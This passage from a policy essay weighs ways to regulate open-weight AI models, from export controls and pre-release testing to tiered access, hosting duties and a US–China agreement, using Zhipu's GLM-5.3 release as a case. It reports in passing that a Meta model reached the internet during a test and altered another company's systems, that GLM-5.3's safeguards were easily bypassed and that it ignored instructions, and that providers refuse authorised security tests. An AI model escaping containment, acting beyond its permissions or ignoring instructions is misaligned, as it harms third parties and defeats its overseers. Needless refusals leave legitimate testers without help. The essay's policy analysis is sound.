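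His main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which the government would set standards for performance and safety and promise to pay developers whose open models met them. It would pay nothing until a developer met the standards, but the total would have to reach tens of billions of dollars. He also wants government agencies to prefer secure American open models when they need to customise models or run them on their own machines. Finally, he wants closed developers to sell the right to distil their models.

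Releasing strong American open-weight models would probably do more for other countries' independence than for safety. Foreign governments would have a second source of strong models, without the faults CAISI found in DeepSeek's, and the US government could not disable copies they had already downloaded. But a safer American model would not stop an attacker from choosing a Chinese one, and researchers have not yet found a safeguard that withstands enough further training. An American model that surpassed the Chinese ones would add risk if its safeguards failed.

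The payments might still improve safety indirectly. Developers would have to meet the government's safety standards to receive them, and Chinese developers could copy the methods used to meet those standards if they worked. However, American open models are still some way from being the obvious choice, since Amazon's Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Countries that had no say

The argument from sovereignty can also favour restriction, because once one country allows a company to publish weights, attackers everywhere can use them. CNAS's July article makes this point about Chinese regulators, who have no reliable way to measure dangerous abilities. If they wrongly judge a model safe, criminals anywhere can adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design.

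Countries that gain the most from free models may also be the least protected against their misuse. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff is an easy target for hackers in any country. Access to biological defences is even less equal. By the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. If someone used an open model to help start an epidemic, the same countries would probably wait longest for a vaccine again.

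Those countries would not necessarily choose restriction. A government might reasonably accept a small added risk in return for AI that works in its own languages and that nobody can take away. Another might want the most dangerous models kept closed, provided its hospitals and security agencies had guaranteed access to them. American and Chinese officials and companies currently make most of these choices for everyone else. Britain was able to ask Washington for an exemption in June, but it had no formal way to object before Zhipu published GLM-5.3.

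## Measures between a ban and unrestricted release

Neither Anthropic nor the signatories of the July letter want a blanket ban on open-weight models. Several narrower measures could reduce the danger, and they differ mainly in whether they take effect before or after people have copies of the weights.

### What a ban would forbid

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on which act the law forbids.

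| Forbidden act | Who could enforce the ban | Who would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | A regulator with power over developers | Developers in other countries |
| Hosting the files, or running the model for customers | Authorities that can fine websites and cloud companies | Foreign sites and people who share files directly |
| Downloading or possessing the weights | Police who can search computers | Anyone who hides a copy |
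| Using the model in a business | Auditors and ordinary regulators | Criminals |

A ban on business use is the easiest to enforce, because companies keep records and fear fines. It is also the least useful against misuse. Amodei pointed out that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects to American bans in general on similar grounds. Copies spread worldwide within minutes of a release, so "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

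MacCarthy thinks this is too pessimistic. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. He adds that governments ban guns and child pornography even though some criminals ignore the law.

Restricting open weights is more like restricting illegal images than guns, because people can copy both weights and images easily and for free. The law still keeps illegal images off mainstream sites, but those sites can recognise a known image by its digital fingerprint. A model's files change whenever someone fine-tunes or compresses them, so the original's fingerprint no longer matches. Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3 links to 37 compressed versions and records about 410,000 downloads in one month. The smallest compressed version listed by KIberblick, a German technology site, is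 217 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download in about five hours.

A ban on hosting open-weight models would deter casual users and inconvenience unskilled criminals, but it would hardly affect a state agency. Only a ban on publishing the weights would take effect before copies exist. Such a ban in the United States might conflict with the right to free speech and would bind only American developers.

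### Where export controls still work

American officials have often turned to export controls, which work by stopping a transfer. Once weights are public, however, nobody needs an American company to transfer them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where someone within the government's reach still controls something that users need.

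Governments can also control a model's weights before they are published. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because foreigners could already download something better. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to comply.

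Governments can also restrict access to a model through the company that hosts it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect at once because Anthropic ran the computers, but the result was crude. Khawam explains that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. If the government had sent Zhipu's American users a similar order about GLM-5.3, no company could have switched off their copies.

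After a model's weights are published, governments can mostly regulate only the hardware it runs on. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that regulating computing power is the only realistically enforceable option, because chips are scarce and traceable while software is neither. This is slightly overstated, since a government can also regulate hosting companies in its territory, but it is true of copies on private machines. Even the hardware is only partly under American control. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 also runs on Ascend chips, which are made by the Chinese company Huawei.

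Zhipu's history shows the limits of these controls. The Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List in January 2025, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3 nineteen months later. The listing may have slowed the company, but it gave the US government no say over the release and did not stop Americans from downloading the model.

### Testing before release

Mandatory testing gives a regulator a say while the weights can still be withheld. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test because the testing company had misconfigured the environment, and then altered another company's internal systems. In August Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights should not excuse Meta from testing the new version as thoroughly as the old one. This is hard to dispute,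 because publishing a model does not make it less capable and prevents Meta from withdrawing it if the tests missed something.

Such testing need not take long, at least for hacking. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published its findings on GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. If CAISI had received the models before release, the same work might have delayed each one by about three weeks. That is a short delay for a developer whose models already trail the closed frontier by four to seven months in AISI's tests. Biological risks are harder to test because a laboratory trial takes months and regulators would usually have to rely on written tests.

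Choosing what to test is a bigger problem. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training, which more than doubled its score for building working attacks. Zhipu acknowledges in the model card that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. Testing GLM-5.2 only as released would have missed abilities that more training could bring out of its already public weights. Testers can fine-tune a model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they may not have the resources of a developer that keeps improving it for months.

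This is one reason to leave a margin of safety. Tse and colleagues recommend that an open model count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They base the limit on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at its worst, and how well society can withstand the harm. By this reasoning, a country that repairs its software quickly and screens orders for synthetic DNA could accept a more capable model. But a published model reaches every country at once, so a developer that judged the risk by the best-prepared country would be accepting danger on behalf of the others.

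### Release in tiers

Testing is more useful if a regulator has options besides approving or forbidding a release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would still be public. If a model exceeded a safety limit but had clear scientific value, its developer could let only approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to sensitive medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

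If a developer lets only approved people download a model's weights, one leak still makes the model public. Suppose each approved person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year. With 50 people, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% (1 − 0.999^50). With 500 people, it is about 39%. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and someone posted them online about a week later.

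A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights never leave it. It also lets the provider keep records and end someone's access. But researchers have to trust the provider with their data and can run only the experiments it supports, and someone has to pay for the computers. Özcan and colleagues accept these drawbacks. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and that most of the world would then have to go without them.

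The tiers also need a common standard. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might give dangerous help with weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that, according to Özcan and colleagues, scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests and had few restrictions. General tests do not measure weapons-related abilities, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous. But if each company sets its own limit, one may release the weights of a model that another would keep closed.

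Özcan and colleagues want government testing institutes to develop shared limits with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. The developer would then present a "safety case", a structured argument that makes precise claims about the model's safety and gives evidence for them. Specialists will not always agree. American reports on AI and biology from RAND and the National Academies conveyed very different levels of urgency, partly because RAND examined general language models and the National Academies examined specialised design tools.

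Tse and colleagues suggest sorting models into three zones. A model in the green zone is acceptable even after hostile modification, and its developer can publish it. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or restricts who gets it. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The yellow zone is difficult because a staged release that ends with public weights removes the restrictions that made the risk tolerable. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of such a release.

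### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios reports that the company planned to spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote the framework with Zhipu, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

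| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Zhipu announces the model, gives selected security partners access, offers to scan open-source projects and publishes a list of flaws its models have found |
| 17 August | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warns that open models this good at hacking would probably make attacks much worse |
| 27 August | Zhipu publishes the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash |
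| 28 August | The full weights appear on Hugging Face |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic reports that simple techniques often defeat the safeguards |
| 29 October | The press reports Irregular's tests, in which the model completed complex attacks |

During the delay, the partners could examine the model in controlled settings, and Zhipu added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive work. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what this achieved. Fasano and colleagues could usually get past the safeguards a month after the release. But no outsider published a comparable test from before the delay, so the safeguards may have improved and still been weak. AsiaOne reports that the model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular.

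The benefit to defenders is just as uncertain. Zhipu published its list of flaws on the day the delay began, so the list can't show what the partners found afterwards. Two weeks is also a short time for repairs. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Even if a fix had been ready on the first day, many users would not have installed it by the last. If half of the organisations still without the fix install it each week, a quarter are still exposed after two weeks, and if only 5% do, about 90% are.

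Before its safety tests were complete, Zhipu also announced how long the delay would be. Tse and colleagues say the company published the weights only after finishing those tests, but they don't name any result that would have led it to withhold them. A fixed delay like this gives defenders notice but does little to test whether the model is safe to release. A delay would do more if release depended on conditions, such as outside testers finishing their work and makers of widely used software distributing fixes for the worst flaws. An upper limit on the delay would stop a regulator from turning those conditions into a permanent ban.

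The two-week delay still set a useful precedent, because Zhipu, which usually publishes quickly, accepted that hacking ability was a reason to wait and that some defenders should have access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for the models best at exploiting flaws. Registration lets a provider keep controlling who uses a model, whereas Zhipu's control ended on 28 August.

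### Duties on hosting companies

Once a developer has published a model, download sites and cloud companies are the main businesses that can still supervise its use. KIberblick reports that Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 requires some companies to pass a security review by Zhipu before using the model commercially. The requirement applies to companies that sell access to models and, with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion over twelve months. This covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security staff, but not small hosts that don't check their users. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has an ordinary open-source licence without the clause.

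A law could instead apply to every host of a listed model, whatever its size. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers and watch for attacks. Download sites would have to verify who downloads a restricted model and remove versions without safeguards. Tse and colleagues support checks of this kind but warn that conditions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

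Sites that host models can automatically inspect uploads to some extent. Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI, whose software scans models for hidden malicious code. Finding dangerous knowledge is much harder because someone has to run the model and test it. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generating models in 2025, so testing them all would be impractical. A more realistic rule would require sites to test only the few most capable models and their modified versions. Researchers have methods for identifying which model another was derived from, but a determined uploader can defeat them.

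These rules should also allow legitimate security work. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial providers regularly refuse to help with tests that a client has authorised in writing, and that running open models locally is currently the only reliable way to do them. It prefers tiered access with real accountability for recipients. A host could apply this principle by verifying security testers once and then letting them work.

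### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act already distinguishes between ordinary open models and the most capable ones. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts developers that publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A licence with special conditions for large companies, such as those for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, might not qualify for the exemption.

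The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the weights are public. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that, for open-weight developers, who can't monitor use after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to users. Tse and colleagues add that anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks becomes legally responsible for the new version. This rule could apply to a company that publishes a version without safeguards, but it is of little use against an anonymous uploader.

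The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact abilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This limit is easy to check but may miss dangerous models. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token. Training usually takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model of that design would reach the limit only after about 42 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 15 trillion. The European Commission can also classify a model below the limit as a systemic risk, and it would need to do so for models that become dangerous after a relatively small amount of further training.

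In the United States, the voluntary government review of new models apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies against a threatened crackdown on Chinese models. He thinks the campaign won more than it should have, because the government could have avoided a ban without exempting open-weight models from safety checks. He also considers the review voluntary in name only, since the government can threaten uncooperative companies with export controls.

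The exemption gives American companies an odd incentive to publish their models' weights. A company that keeps its weights private faces government review before release, while one that publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model does not. Özcan and colleagues had warned in 2025 that Europe might end up with such a two-tier system. CAISI tests prominent open models, but it assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after their weights were public. The framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not confirm whether the exemption had changed.

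### Whether a strict test is a disguised ban

Defenders of open models object that no open model could pass a serious safety test, because users can always remove the safeguards. A test that requires safeguards nobody can remove would effectively ban open models.

MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones. This is true, but it does not answer the objection, because the provider of a closed model has other controls. A better reply is that regulators can choose a test that measures what a model can do with its safeguards removed, and a model without dangerous abilities would pass easily.

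The table compares four possible tests using invented scores for dangerous ability, from 0 to 100. Without safeguards, the small model scores 10, the middle one 68 and the most capable one 90. All three score below 20 with their safeguards on. The best model already public scores 65 without safeguards.

| Condition for release | Small model | Middle model | Most capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 50 with safeguards on | Passes | Passes | Passes |
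| Has safeguards that nobody can remove | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Scores below 50 without safeguards | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Scores no more than 10 points above the best public model, without safeguards | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The objection is correct about the second test, which fails even a harmless model. The first test is useless for open weights because an attacker would remove the safeguards. The third and fourth tests both allow most open models and block the most capable one, but they differ on the middle model. Withholding that model would achieve little while a similar one is public. However, the fourth test also needs a fixed baseline, or the limit would rise with every release.

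For the most capable model, the test amounts to a ban, at least until defences improve or someone finds a way to remove the dangerous ability from its weights. MacCarthy accepts this and argues that reviews have no force if they can't lead to a ban. Tiers make the ban less severe, since the developer of a model that fails could still offer it in a sandbox or as a supervised service.

Thresholds can also spare small developers the cost of testing. Mishcon de Reya approves of Anthropic's proposal to exempt them but doubts that AI companies should set the thresholds alone. If the exemption depended on a model's abilities rather than its developer's size, a small team that made a powerful public model more dangerous would still have to test it.

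### Developers in other countries

The other main objection is that a test in one country does not bind developers elsewhere. An American rule could delay Meta's next model while a Chinese company publishes a better one. MacCarthy replies that the United States could require every model, open or closed, American or foreign, to pass a test before entering its market. He also wants an agreement with China, and thinks this requirement would give the United States leverage in negotiating one. In his view, the government gives up that leverage by leaving open models out of its review.

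Market access matters to companies that hope to earn money from American customers, and Moonshot's licence terms for Kimi K3 suggest that it is one of them. But a developer that gives its model away to gain influence, or because its government wants it to, could ignore the American market. The condition also wouldn't stop attackers from downloading the weights elsewhere. It is therefore more useful for encouraging foreign developers to test their models than for preventing misuse.

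MacCarthy believes the two governments could cooperate against cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control if their common interest is clear, narrow and technical. He points out that they already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres. In August, he hoped that talks on AI safety due to begin in September would extend this cooperation.

Biological risk looks like the best starting point for a shared standard. Neither government would gain from helping an amateur start an epidemic that could reach its own population, whereas both use hacking against rivals and so have a reason to avoid limits on it. Both have also joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Filtering biological knowledge out of training data seems to work better than filtering out hacking knowledge, so developers could meet the standard without giving up much that their customers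 want.

An agreement on publishing weights would be easier to check than most arms agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspection system, partly because a weapons laboratory can look like an ordinary one. Anyone can download and test published weights, so a developer could not hide a violation for long. But people would already have copies by the time a violation was found, so each government would still have to test models before release and trust the others to do the same. Since only a few companies can train models near the frontier, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of them. France, where Mistral is based, would also need to join.
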